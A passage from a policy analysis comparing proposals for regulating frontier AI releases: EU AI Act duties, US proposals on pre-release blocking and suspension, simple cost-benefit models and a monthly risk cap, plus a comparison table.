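The European Union imposes duties on AI developers but does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though withdrawal comes too late if the developer has already published the weights. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The EU has a clearer power to suspend models than the United States has, and clearer grounds for using it.

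### Should anyone be able to block a release?

The main American proposals disagree about what should happen when a model fails its tests. Anthropic wants testing modelled on aviation, and it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. In its June statement, it argued that this power should come from a law and that the process should be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It wants the same rules for every frontier developer.

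OpenAI also supports mandatory government testing before release, but under its plan the evaluator could not block a model. When it announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, the company objected that government control over access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It wanted the same process to apply to each new model.

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would make vetting mandatory. This would prevent developers from skipping review, which is now voluntary. The developers most worried about the results have the most reason to skip it, so voluntary tests may miss the models that most need testing.

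Dean Ball, whose proposal with Ramakrishnan to regulate companies instead of individual models is discussed above, would have developers publish their safety frameworks and submit to private audits. This would need fewer officials and give them less opportunity to demand favours. However, a company with a weak framework could pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that framework.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring approval before release. The June episode supports part of the case against requiring approval. Officials withdrew a model over a weakness that, by Anthropic's account, gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the public never saw the evidence. But without approval, society has to rely on liability and criminal law, which have the shortcomings described at the start.

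The earlier example shows what this disagreement depends on. A system has a 0.6 chance of being safe. It is worth 100 if safe and does harm H if not. Suppose the regulator blocks every unsafe system but also wrongly blocks a share e of the safe ones. Giving it this power is better than letting every finished system out if

e < 0.4H / 60

If an unsafe system would do 20 of harm, the power to block releases is worth having only if the regulator wrongly blocks fewer than 13% of safe systems. If the harm is 100, the limit rises to 67%. Above 150, even a regulator that blocked everything would do better than free release. If the tests catch only half of the unsafe systems, the two limits fall to 7% and 33%. Someone who expects moderate harm and erratic officials should therefore side with Cato, while someone who expects a catastrophe should accept even a rather bad regulator.

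An evaluator that cannot block releases produces a smaller surplus than a regulator that can, but a larger one than no checks at all. The earlier example, with harm of 100 and wrongful refusals of 10%, gave a surplus of 34 if the regulator could block systems and zero if nobody checked them. If developers follow an evaluator's advice half the time, the surplus is 17. Publishing the advice would make it harder to ignore, but a developer that is behind its competitors or close to bankruptcy has the most to gain from ignoring it. OpenAI's approach has a legal advantage, since a test that cannot stop a release is less likely to count as a prior restraint on speech.

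### Suspending a model that has passed

Testing before release would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic says that it, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's report still followed. A licensing law therefore has to cover suspension as well as approval.

The Center for American Progress makes the most detailed proposal for suspension. Congress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These limits would apply whichever law the government relied on. Otherwise, officials could avoid the safeguards in a new licensing law by using export controls instead. The Center describes two bills,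 the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging reports like Amazon's, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Each method of bypassing safeguards would be scored on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, because much weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could write such a scale into its rules, for example by allowing immediate suspension only above a certain score. The regulator should set that threshold itself, because the companies drafting the scale make the products that could be suspended.

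### Which proposals deal with scarcity

The table sets current practice beside the proposals.

| Arrangement | When the check happens | Can it stop a release? | Does it make the right to deploy scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States now | Before limited release, and informally before general release | In practice, through requests and export controls | No, but officials ration early access |
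| China now | Before public release | Yes | No |
| European Union now | Duties before and after release | No, but the Commission can restrict a model later | No |
| Anthropic | Before release | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Before release | No | No |
| Third Way | Before release | Yes, if passing is a condition of release | No |
| Dean Ball | At audits | Not by itself | No |
| Cato Institute | No approval check | No | No |
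| Center for American Progress | When a danger appears | Temporarily | No |
| AI Futures Project | Every month | Yes, if a release would exceed the cap | Yes, if developers share one cap |

Most of these proposals would let any number of developers deploy, so the question of whether approval or allocation should come first does not arise. One exception may be the plan from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. That plan would cap risk month by month, and whether this would limit the number of developers depends on whose risk counts toward the cap.

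Suppose a cap limits the chance of catastrophe to 0.1% a month. If each developer has its own cap, the cap works like a safety standard. Four developers at their caps would create a combined risk of about 0.4% a month, or 4.7% a year, and more developers would add more risk. If all developers share one cap, the yearly risk can't exceed about 1.2%, however many there are. If four systems each add 0.04% a month, only two can be in use at once, and someone has to choose which. All four would fit if each developer cut its system's risk to 0.025%, so a shared cap also gives developers a reason to make their systems safer.

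A shared cap would also make the regulator decide whether approval or allocation comes first. It could approve first, estimating the risk of finished systems and then dividing the cap among them, which leaves some developers with systems they can't use. Or it could allocate first, giving each developer a share before training and requiring its system to fit within that share. A developer whose system turned out riskier than expected would then have to improve it, buy part of a rival's share if the rules allowed, or wait for a later month.

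Nobody can yet distinguish a system with a 0.04% monthly risk of catastrophe from one with a 0.025% risk, and a developer could be worth billions more with the lower figure. A regulator could start with cruder limits on things it can measure, such as computing power or the number of users, and adjust them each month as evidence arrived. The capacity allowed under those limits would still be scarce, so the regulator would need to decide how to allocate it before developers began to compete for a share.
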